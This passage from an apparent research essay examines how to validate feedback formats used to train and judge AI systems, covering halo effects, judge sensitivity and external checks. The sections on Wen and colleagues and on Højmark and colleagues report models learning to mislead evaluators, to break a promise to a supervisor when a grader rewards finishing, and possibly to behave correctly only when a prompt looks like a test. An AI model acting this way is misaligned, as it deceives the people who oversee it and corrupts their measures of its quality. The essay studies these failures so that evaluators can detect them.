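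The accuracy ratings correlate more strongly with the ratings of how confident an answer sounded than with the accuracy comparisons. If a developer reported only the 0.55 correlation between the two accuracy measures, readers would miss this and could take the figure as decent evidence that both formats measure accuracy. Even the narrow pass is doubtful, because with 300 responses each correlation has a standard error of about 0.04.

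The average correlations give a rough breakdown of the variance in a typical score. Different attributes in different formats correlate at 0.49 on average, so about 49% of the variance is common to all the scores. The same attribute in different formats correlates at 0.58, so another 9% is specific to the attribute. Different attributes in the same format correlate at 0.61, so another 12% is specific to the format. The remaining 30% is noise and anything specific to a single score.

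The 49% is the hardest part to interpret. Campbell and Fiske had the same problem with a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used verbal and pictorial questions. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance came from a general factor, 21.5% from the form of the questions and only 11.5% from the subject. The general factor might have been practical competence, or it might have been something about the testing, such as the multiple-choice format or differences in motivation. Campbell and Fiske thought nobody could tell which without adding more varied methods and less related traits. Similarly, in the invented matrix, accurate answers may really sound more confident, or evaluators may give answers they like higher scores on everything.

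Most feedback datasets lack the data to fill even this small matrix. Campbell and Fiske complained that psychologists usually published only part of it, either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one. The Nvidia dataset contains both parts. Its annotators scored five attributes but made only one overall choice between the responses, so nobody can check whether comparisons of correctness agree with ratings of correctness.

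### Experts scoring summaries

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of the matrix to machine-written text. It used news summaries by 17 models, which three experts had scored from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Each expert counted as a method, so the matrix tested agreement between experts who all used the same format.

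Experts agreed well with one another on coherence (rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81) and relevance (0.72 to 0.79). But each expert's coherence scores also correlated with that expert's relevance scores, at 0.65 to 0.71. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the experts were scoring the same underlying characteristic in both cases.

Fluency looks worse in the same table. One expert's fluency scores correlated at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other experts' fluency scores, but at 0.74 and 0.72 with their *relevance* scores. That breaks Campbell and Fiske's requirement that different methods correlate more strongly when they measure the same attribute than when they measure different ones, which they thought almost too obvious to state. With only 17 models, though, some of these differences could be due to chance.

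Scores from a language model were even less specific. Xiao and colleagues tested G-Eval, a method for prompting a language model to score a particular quality, with the now obsolete GPT-4. Its coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' judgments of coherence, but at 0.75 with their judgments of fluency and of relevance. A developer who checked only for agreement would have accepted any of these correlations.

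### Halo

Halo is the tendency for one overall impression to influence the scores for every attribute. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, citing a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He considered this unreasonably high, but based that judgment only on common sense.

Some algebra shows why a high correlation between attribute scores can't prove halo. Write an evaluator's score for attribute $a$ as $S_a = Q_a + H + \varepsilon_a$, where $Q_a$ is the response's real standing on the attribute, $H$ is the evaluator's overall impression and $\varepsilon_a$ is noise. If $H$ is unrelated to the real attributes, then for two attributes $a$ and $b$

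$$\text{Cov}(S_a, S_b) = \text{Cov}(Q_a, Q_b) + \text{Var}(H)$$

A covariance of 0.6 between one evaluator's scores for $a$ and $b$ could be entirely real, or it could be 0.1 of real association and 0.5 of halo. A second evaluator with independent impressions can separate the two, because one evaluator's scores for $a$ and the other's scores for $b$ covary only through the real association. Having the same evaluator switch from ratings to comparisons probably won't separate them, because an impression that carries over is a form of shared evaluator bias.

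Objective measures can also separate quality from other attributes. Campbell and Fiske describe a 1956 study by Mayo in which peers rated 166 people on intelligence and effort. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, while objective measures of the two traits correlated at only 0.10. The peer ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.46 with the objective measures of both intelligence and effort.

In the experts' scores for summaries, by contrast, coherence and relevance correlated almost as strongly when different experts scored them (0.65 on average) as when the same expert scored both (0.67). Individual experts' impressions therefore explain almost none of the correlation. Either the models that wrote coherent summaries also picked relevant content, or all three experts confused the two qualities in the same way.

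### An audit of essay graders

Halo is difficult to measure even with plenty of data. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), 12 language models scored 977 Portuguese essays on the five competencies of a Brazilian national exam. The correlations between a judge's scores for different competencies averaged 0.48 to 0.79, depending on the judge. Sunkavalli did not count these as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to be good at several things.

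The audit instead used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted one. If a judge's residuals for an essay tend to be high together or low together, a single impression of the essay may have influenced those scores, so the audit measured halo as the average correlation between residuals.

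Nobody had recorded who originally graded the Portuguese essays, so Sunkavalli's preset plan compared the language models with trained people who had graded two sets of English essays. The models showed more halo than the people, and the difference slightly exceeded the margin set beforehand. But the models and the people had scored different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the same English essays as the people, on the same traits.

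| Essays | Halo in language models | Halo in trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese for models, English for people | average 0.26 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| English set 7 for both | median 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 for both | median 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

With the same essays and criteria, the typical language model showed *less* halo than either person. The people's halo figures also rose a lot, although their scores were the same as before. The only change was that Sunkavalli now fitted the statistical model to people and language models together. A likely explanation is that the earlier version estimated an essay's quality from the human scores alone, so it treated an impression that both people shared as quality. Sunkavalli says it is unresolved whether models or people show more halo, and admits that a different first result might not have prompted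 the second comparison.

The audit also tested whether scoring each competency in a separate call, instead of all five at once, reduces the halo. Across six of the cheaper models, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on the same 125 essays, though one model didn't improve. Separate calls keep a model's other scores out of its context, but its overall judgment of the essay can still affect every score. Even so, developers who collect attribute scores should use separate calls, and if they use human annotators, they can assign each attribute to a different one.

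### Latent-variable versions and their problems

Noise can make a good measure fail the discriminant test. In the invented matrix, Spearman's correction for unreliability raises the agreement on accuracy from 0.55 to 0.73 and the correlation between the accuracy and tone ratings from 0.65 to 0.81, so accuracy still fails. With other numbers, the correction can reverse the result. Suppose both attributes have reliabilities of 0.90 in ratings and 0.50 in comparisons. Suppose also that the agreement on accuracy across formats is 0.50, and that accuracy and tone correlate at 0.60 within ratings and 0.30 within comparisons. Accuracy then fails the requirement that its agreement across formats exceed the correlations between different attributes in the same format, because 0.50 is below 0.60. After the correction, accuracy passes, because the agreement is 0.75 and the correlations with tone are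 0.67 within ratings and 0.60 within comparisons.

Many psychologists now use latent-variable models, which treat each score as a mixture of an attribute, a method and noise, and estimate all three from the data. The version closest to the original idea has a factor for every attribute and every method, and lets the methods correlate. According to Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, software fitting this version often fails to settle on a solution or produces impossible results such as negative variances, even with simulated data built to fit the model.

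Simpler versions are more stable because they rely on assumptions. One version assumes that the methods are unrelated. For feedback, that would mean assuming that ratings and comparisons share no bias, which is what the developer wants to find out. If they did share a bias, the model would include it as part of the attributes. Experts don't agree on which version to use.

Marsh and colleagues propose a more modest approach, in which researchers ask several questions about each attribute with each method, fit a model that only removes the noise, and apply the 1959 requirements to the resulting correlations. The software also gives a standard error for each difference between correlations, so researchers no longer have to judge narrow passes by eye.

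They demonstrated this on 18,047 eighth-grade students, treating five school subjects as the methods and measuring five traits, such as interest and achievement, in each. Scores for the same trait in different subjects had an average correlation of 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. Achievement scores in biology correlated at 0.71 to 0.82 with those in the other four subjects, so achievement scores hardly distinguished one subject from another.

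For feedback, this approach needs more questions than developers usually ask. Marsh and colleagues recommend at least three questions for each combination of attribute and method, and more than 200 cases. To measure accuracy, evaluators might judge which of two responses contains fewer false statements, which supports its claims better and which is safer to rely on, and then rate single responses on the same three points. Each response would count as a case, but 200 responses provide less information if they answer only 20 prompts than if they answer 200. Like Spearman's correction, this approach removes noise but not halo.

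### What people perceive and what they reward

People may also use an attribute's name to mean something a developer didn't intend. Chen, Zheng and Zhu studied this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants said how much they valued seven attributes of AI responses, such as being "factual and informative", and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a 1–100 scale.

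Among responses to the same prompt, each standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the model and other features of the text. Lists and headings were also associated with higher ratings, although the survey hadn't asked about either. When people chose a response that was longer than the alternatives, they tended to describe it as more factual and informative. The density of numbers and names, a crude measure of factual content, was almost unrelated to whether they described it this way. The link with length is weak, and a longer answer may be more informative. But if factuality scores rise along with length, a developer can't assume that factual accuracy has improved.

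Chen and colleagues also tested whether people reward what they say they value. The researchers first measured attributes from the text of each response, for instance by counting caution phrases as a sign of safety. People who cared more about an attribute gave hardly any more weight to these measures, with an average coefficient of 0.08. The researchers then measured each model's attributes by how other participants had perceived its responses. The coefficient rose to 0.93, so people who cared about safety, for example, tended to prefer models that others found safe.

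That result could still have come from general liking, because models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on all seven, with an average correlation of 0.92 between the sets of perceptions. Chen and colleagues therefore ran what was in effect a discriminant test. They paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute, such as the importance of safety with perceived creativity, and the average coefficient fell from 0.93 to −0.06. When they kept the correct pairs but removed what all seven perceptions had in common, a smaller effect of 0.29 remained.

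People can distinguish attributes even when the scores for them correlate very highly, so a high correlation doesn't prove confusion or a halo effect. The perceptions were collected only for responses that people had chosen, and all the models are now old. The test also doesn't show that people can recognize a false statement, only that they distinguish seeming factual from seeming creative.

### Which attributes should improve and which should stay still

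Differences among existing responses don't predict what training will change, so a developer should also look at the gain in each attribute, and write down before training which attributes should improve. If the aim is accuracy, accuracy should rise in every format, but there is no obvious reason for confident tone or decorative formatting to increase. Length is less clear, because adding a missing fact makes a response longer.

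The table gives invented gains in standard deviations, with the gain in ratings before the slash and the gain in comparisons after it.

| Attribute | Expected change | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | rise | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.40 / 0.35 |
| Confident tone | none | 0.04 / −0.02 | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| Decorative formatting | none | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.28 |

Both models keep nearly all of their accuracy gain when the feedback format changes, so testing for convergence can't distinguish them. Model A improved on the intended attribute and almost nothing else, but Model B's accuracy scores may have risen because its answers sound more confident.

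We can use edited answers to estimate roughly how much of Model B's gain this explains. Suppose making answers sound one standard deviation more confident, without changing any facts, raises their accuracy ratings by 0.5 standard deviations. Model B's change in tone would then account for about 0.23 of the 0.40 gain, and its formatting might account for some of the rest.

All the scores can also move together because the judge has changed. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge lowered the scores of the same essays by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. The same version of a judge should therefore score the answers from all the models being compared. Neither a stricter judge nor a halo effect can fully explain attribute scores that move in opposite directions, as those for completeness and conciseness did in the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and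 colleagues.

A stable score is reassuring only if the score would have changed when the attribute did. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both invariance, which is how often a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that shouldn't matter, and sensitivity, which is how often the verdict changes after an edit that should. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict, for example, has perfect invariance but no sensitivity.

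One study tested whether seven language-model judges could tell when scientific claims went beyond their evidence, and had people decide which edits should change the verdict. The judges scored 0.945 on invariance (keeping the verdict when an edit shouldn't change it) but only 0.319 on sensitivity (changing the verdict when an edit should). All seven were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim more emphatic, for instance by removing a hedge. A developer who relies on such a judge could easily conclude that a model's tone hadn't changed when the model had become overconfident. The developer can check for this by deleting the hedges from some answers and seeing how often the judge's score for tone changes.

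The choice of attributes also matters, because a discriminant test covers only those the developer includes. Campbell and Fiske note that social poise is probably easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but that a test of poise should also differ from a test of leadership. Likewise, it is easy to show that evaluators can tell accuracy from decorative formatting, but much harder to show that they can tell it from plausibility, since an invented goal total can seem as precise and well informed as a real one.

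## Checking agreed results against evidence outside the feedback

A developer can't detect an error that evaluators make in every format by adding more formats, so the developer also needs a criterion outside the feedback. Two older studies used such a criterion, and they show how large the gap between approval and correctness can get.

### Approval that rose without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small, now obsolete models on tasks with known answers. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Careful readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answers. The other wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem, an average of 34 per problem.

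Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 programming students judged a model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning, using 250 questions in each task. They didn't know which version had written each answer. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
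|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on pairwise votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of single answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. A short formula shows how approval can rise anyway. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, and evaluators approve a share $h$ of the correct answers and $m$ of the wrong ones, then

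$$\text{Approval} = p\,h + (1-p)\,m$$

Suppose half the answers are correct before and after training, and $h$ doesn't change. Raising $m$ from 46.7% to 70.2% then raises approval by almost 12 points, more than the 9.4 points in the first row.

In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's passed 58.3%. But the trained model's program was hard to read and passed every test the evaluators wrote themselves, whereas the untrained model's was clearly organized and failed early. An evaluator who relied on those tests would have rated the worse program higher and also preferred it in a comparison.

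The first row of the table involves a real change of format. The reward model was trained on choices by users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where people pick the better of two answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw one answer at a time and rated their confidence that it was correct, in five steps from 0% to 100%. The gain in approval carried over to a different format and different people, so a developer without the answer key would have counted it as retained. We can't calculate what share of the gain carried over, because nobody also judged the answers in pairs. The second row involves no change of format, and the reward in the third came from a program that imitated human checking, so those two results only suggest that another format wouldn't have helped. Wen and colleagues leave open whether people giving more detailed feedback would be harder to mislead.

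The question-answering setup favored persuasion unusually strongly. Three minutes is far too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. The paper also lists only the question and the options as the model's training input, not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it had little chance of becoming more accurate, and training would have favored invented quotations.

The model could still improve somewhat, because its correctness rose when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. Approval rose only slightly or even fell, partly because the model's arguments for its right answers weren't very convincing. Someone looking only at approval would have mistaken a real gain for a failure.

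### Two formats that favored assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested two feedback formats. One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of answers from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained specific kinds of error. A third group rated how assertive the answers were. Hidden instructions had made some of the 1,500 answers more cautious and others more assertive. The researchers then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

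| Style of answer | Marked as factually wrong by crowdworkers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at only about a tenth of it for assertive ones. The overall ratings also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. A developer would therefore have seen assertive answers score better in both formats, each used by a separate group. The ratings may be partly right, since an assertive answer can be more useful in other ways, but that does not apply to the error checks, which were about facts.

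The 300 checked answers covered five styles, so there were at most about 60 of each. The difference between the researchers' 24.6% and 12.5% is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it isn't certain that the assertive answers contained more errors. It is much clearer that crowdworkers missed most of the errors in them.

Hosking and colleagues didn't train a model on these judgments, but they found that Llama 2 13B, which had learned from human preferences by reinforcement learning, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. They call this evidence about training preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

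### Models that learn to side with their grader

Sounding assertive is a fixed habit that happens to please evaluators. A model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. This strategy is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

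*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model had learned about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model had behaved.

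Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish. The table shows how often they broke the promise. The early and late versions come from the same OpenAI o3 training run, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
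|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the grader's preferences also influenced harmless choices of coding style more as training went on. The model's response to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities. The evidence covers one training run, and the increase was uncertain in some sets of tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways.

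Højmark and colleagues did not vary the feedback format, so what follows is an inference. The earlier equation treated shared evaluator bias as a fixed feature of the answers, with each new format judging the same answers again. But a model that optimizes for the grader's approval can change its answers. If the prompt mentions a rubric, it can cover more points, and if the task looks like a side-by-side comparison, it can write something that stands out. If it can't detect which format the evaluators will use, it does best by producing what graders usually reward, which is mostly what the formats have in common. In either case, the gain appears wherever the model predicts that its answer will be graded.

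Such a model might also give correct answers when a prompt looks like a test with an answer key, but answers that are convincing and not necessarily correct on other prompts. Prompts used as an external check should therefore look like ordinary requests.

### Verified answers on some of the prompts

The best check is to include prompts whose answers the developer can verify, such as factual questions with reliable records or programming tasks with thorough tests. Evaluators judge the model's answers in every format without seeing the correct ones. The developer then compares the gain in approval with the gain in correctness, and counts how often evaluators approve wrong answers before and after training. In the earlier Bayesian example, such a check raised the probability that training had improved real quality far more than adding a third format did.

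Detecting a small gain requires many verified prompts. If exactly one of the two models is correct on 20% of the prompts, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about $\sqrt{0.20/n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts. That is 2.2 percentage points with 400 prompts and 1 point with 2,000. A gain of 3 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance with 400 prompts but fairly clear with 2,000.

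Labels that look like an external check on quality may partly reflect style. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues tried to predict the labels in public datasets from surface features such as length and punctuation. Given both responses, their predictor matched 62.4% of the labels in RewardBench and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, compared with 50% for guessing. Always choosing the shorter response matched 59.7% of the RewardBench labels. A model could therefore improve somewhat on these labels by changing only its style. They recommend reporting how far careful people outperform such a predictor. A developer can run the same test on verified prompts and replace them if a rule based on length does well.

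Checking a model's responses against verified answers only works for questions whose answers someone can verify. A model may become more accurate about football records without getting better at planning a trip, so this check only supports a claim about correctness on similar questions. The developer has to rely on weaker evidence for a broader claim.

### Planted errors

When there is no answer key, developers can still test the evaluators by adding known errors to answers and checking whether the scores fall. If both the raters and the people making comparisons miss most of the errors, their agreement that a model has become more accurate is weak evidence that it has.

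The seven language-model judges in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues did poorly on such a test. Their average invariance was 0.945, but their average sensitivity was only 0.319. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reacted to 56% of the relevant edits, while Llama 4 Scout reacted to 9%. On average, the judges reacted to 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, such as by changing "some" to "all", but only 21.0% of those that removed a hedge.

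On these figures, an unchanged verdict is only weak evidence that an edit was irrelevant. Suppose an edit is equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant. If the verdict changes, the probability that it was relevant rises from 50% to about 85%, because $0.319/(0.319 + 0.055) = 0.85$. If the verdict stays the same, the probability falls only to 42%, because $0.681/(0.681 + 0.945) = 0.42$. So when a judge gives two models the same accuracy score, it is still quite possible that their real accuracy differs.

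People have to check the planted edits too. Chen and colleagues had three annotators read 478 edited sentences without knowing which version was the edit. A majority of the annotators confirmed only 246 of the 288 edits meant to make a claim stronger or broader. In an early batch of supposedly neutral edits, which added filler such as "as is well known", most annotators thought the claim itself had changed in about two-thirds of cases. A developer who rewrites answers to sound more assertive "without changing the facts" could easily change the claims too.

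Evaluators may also catch a planted flaw for the wrong reason. When Hosking and colleagues showed people an answer to a different prompt, people rated it below the other answer they were shown over 97% of the time. But in what looks like a halo effect, people checking for errors also marked these misplaced answers as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

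Planted errors rank below verified answers because they test the evaluators and not the trained model, whose errors may be harder to spot. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap in a different kind of detector, which reads a model's internal activity. It recognized flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on flawed programs from Wen and colleagues' own model, where the flaws were an unintended result of training. Catching planted errors is therefore a minimum requirement for evaluators.

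### Experts with more time or tools

Experts can judge answers that have no answer key and that no one has edited. In the simplest design, they see a random sample of the old and new models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and judge them in the same format the original evaluators used. If the experts find a smaller gain than the original evaluators did, those evaluators were probably rewarding something that experts don't value.

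Giving evaluators extra time probably matters more than their having a professional title. The people who chose the correct answers for Wen and colleagues' passages were ordinary careful readers, but they had as long as they needed, and three to five of them answered each question. Tools help only if people use them well. The programming students could write and run their own tests, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's (558 seconds against 540). Their error rate still rose from 31.3% to 45.7% because their tests were too simple.

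Expert judgments are still opinions, and the researchers who checked answers in the Hosking study acknowledged that their labels were not strictly unbiased. HealthBench relies only partly on expert judgment, because physicians wrote its criteria but a language model usually applies them. Judgments from a few experts are most useful when they disagree with the crowd's, because the developer can then examine those answers to find out what the crowd missed.

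### Later behavior, and formats ranked against it

What people do with an answer is also evidence, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested change or deletes it a week later, or whether a traveler follows a plan or gives up on it. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using language models as judges, points out that agreement with a reference score is only one aspect of validity, and that an evaluation should also consider the consequences of using the scores.

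Behavior is the weakest of the four checks for a single model, because many other things affect it. A traveler may abandon a good plan because of the weather, and a patient may follow bad advice and recover anyway. But behavior can cover kinds of quality that have no answer key, and researchers can use it to compare feedback formats by how well each predicts behavior.

Survey researchers have checked results from different question formats against real votes. Until 2003, many Swiss municipalities held referendums to decide which immigrants could become citizens. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) compared these votes with survey responses about hypothetical immigrants. Some survey designs used vignettes (short descriptions of a person), and others used conjoint profiles (lists of attributes). For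 each design, they estimated how much each attribute, such as country of origin, changed support for an applicant, and compared these effects with those in the real votes.

The surveys reproduced the real effects well. The most accurate design was a paired conjoint, in which people judged two immigrants side by side. Its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

This gives some support to side-by-side judgment, at least for people choosing between applicants on a list of attributes. But real decisions have components that surveys lack, as Yamamoto told MIT News, and the surveys took place years after the votes. The result is weak evidence that comparisons are also the best format for medical advice.

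The method is easier to apply in other settings than the result. A developer could estimate how much each feature of a code suggestion raises the chance that programmers still use it a month later, and then estimate how much the same features affect ratings and comparisons. These invented effects are in percentage points.

| Feature of the suggestion | Effect on later use | Effect in ratings | Effect in comparisons |
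|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug | +30 | +12 | +20 |
| Longer explanation | 0 | +8 | +5 |
| Confident tone | 0 | +6 | +10 |

Ratings differ from later use by an average of 10.7 points and comparisons by 8.3, so comparisons predict it better overall. The table also shows that evaluators share a bias across both formats: they favor long explanations and a confident tone, which make no difference to later use. The developer could not have found this bias by comparing the formats only with each other.

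Behavior can itself be a poor standard. According to MIT News, earlier work by Hainmueller and Hangartner found that immigrants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 40 percent less likely to gain Swiss citizenship than otherwise similar applicants. A survey design that matched the votes perfectly would have reproduced that disadvantage. Matching the votes suited the aim of Hainmueller and colleagues, who were trying to predict how people vote, but a developer who wants to train a fair model would need another standard.

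### Coherence tests when there is no right answer

Economists often have to value things that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. In stated-preference economics, they ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, or how much they would pay for it. There is no market price to check the answers against, so economists mainly check whether the answers change as theory predicts. Fewer people should support a policy as its cost rises, and a policy that delivers everything another one does and more should be worth at least as much. Economists call this theoretical validity, and they test it alongside reliability and agreement between question formats.

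In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied these tests to six language models, using a published survey about water quality. In the referendum format, each model advised a household with a stated income to vote yes or no on a policy that would cost between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. The study covered nine policies and three income levels, with ten answers per question. In an earlier round, they had used a second format with the four older models, asking for the highest acceptable tax.

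The models' answers in the two formats contradicted each other. For a household earning $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote every time, even at $3,000. But when it had to name a maximum for a household earning $100,000, its typical answers for the nine policies ranged from $575 to $1,650. GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time at $3,000 but named maximums of $400 to $1,200. The higher income in the open-ended questions should have raised the maximums, so it can't explain the conflict.

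When formats disagree, checking whether the answers behave as theory predicts (theoretical validity) helps show which one is wrong. Haiku's votes in the referendum didn't respond to the price, so they don't measure how much the policy is worth. A habit of answering yes could explain this. The prompt always listed "No" first, and Alexander and Kling had not yet tested the opposite order. Haiku's open-ended answers were also questionable, because they were 2.8 times as high when it could reason first as when it had to reply with only a number.

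The two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that Alexander and Kling could score. Yet their estimated values averaged about four and six times those of the original survey's respondents. The models' answers could be coherent but wrong, though the respondents aren't necessarily right. A model that always recommended the same share of household income, with a discount for distant rivers, could pass many of these tests without weighing anything. Neither model answered the open-ended question, so the study doesn't show whether newer models' answers agree across formats.

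Developers can write similar tests for feedback. If two travel plans are identical except that one costs less, evaluators shouldn't prefer the expensive one. If the user has a small child, evaluators should favor a plan with a six-hour hike less than they otherwise would. Hsee's dinnerware experiment works as such a test, and side-by-side judgments passed it while separate judgments failed. When two formats disagree about a poem or a travel plan, the format that fails these tests deserves less trust.

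### When considered preference is the target

On another view, a good response to many open-ended requests, such as a poem, is one that readers would prefer after careful thought, and it has no further hidden quality for evaluators to detect. The developer is trying to measure that preference. Agreement between formats then matters more, because it shows that the preference doesn't depend on how somebody asked the question.

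Agreement across formats doesn't yet show that the preference is a considered one, because two quick formats can both record the same first impression. On this view, $Q$ in the earlier equations is what evaluators would prefer after reflection, and shared bias is the difference between that and their quick reactions. If the annotator who chose the rambling story in the "peeling" example had read the list of broken rules and still preferred that story, the preference would count for more.

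A developer can test whether agreement between ratings and comparisons reflects considered preference by asking evaluators to review a sample of their judgments. Evaluators see how they rated and compared the same two answers, along with any relevant facts and objections, and decide which judgments they stand by. If they usually keep a preference that both formats showed, the agreement was good evidence of considered preference, but if they often abandon it, the agreement reflected only first impressions. Evaluators may stick to an earlier choice to avoid looking inconsistent, so some should see the facts and objections before making any judgments.

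Some preferences stay unstable however many judgments a developer collects. The prominence effect suggests that people partly work out their trade-offs while answering, so someone who has never thought about how much brevity matters to them may give one answer when rating and another when choosing. When there is no stable preference to find, the developer has to choose a trade-off openly or let users choose their own.

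Even on this view, facts need checking. The readers who approved a wrong answer because of invented statistics wanted a correct one, and most would presumably have withdrawn their approval if they had known the statistics were false. Their considered preference depended on whether the statistics were true, which they could not have learned from any feedback format.
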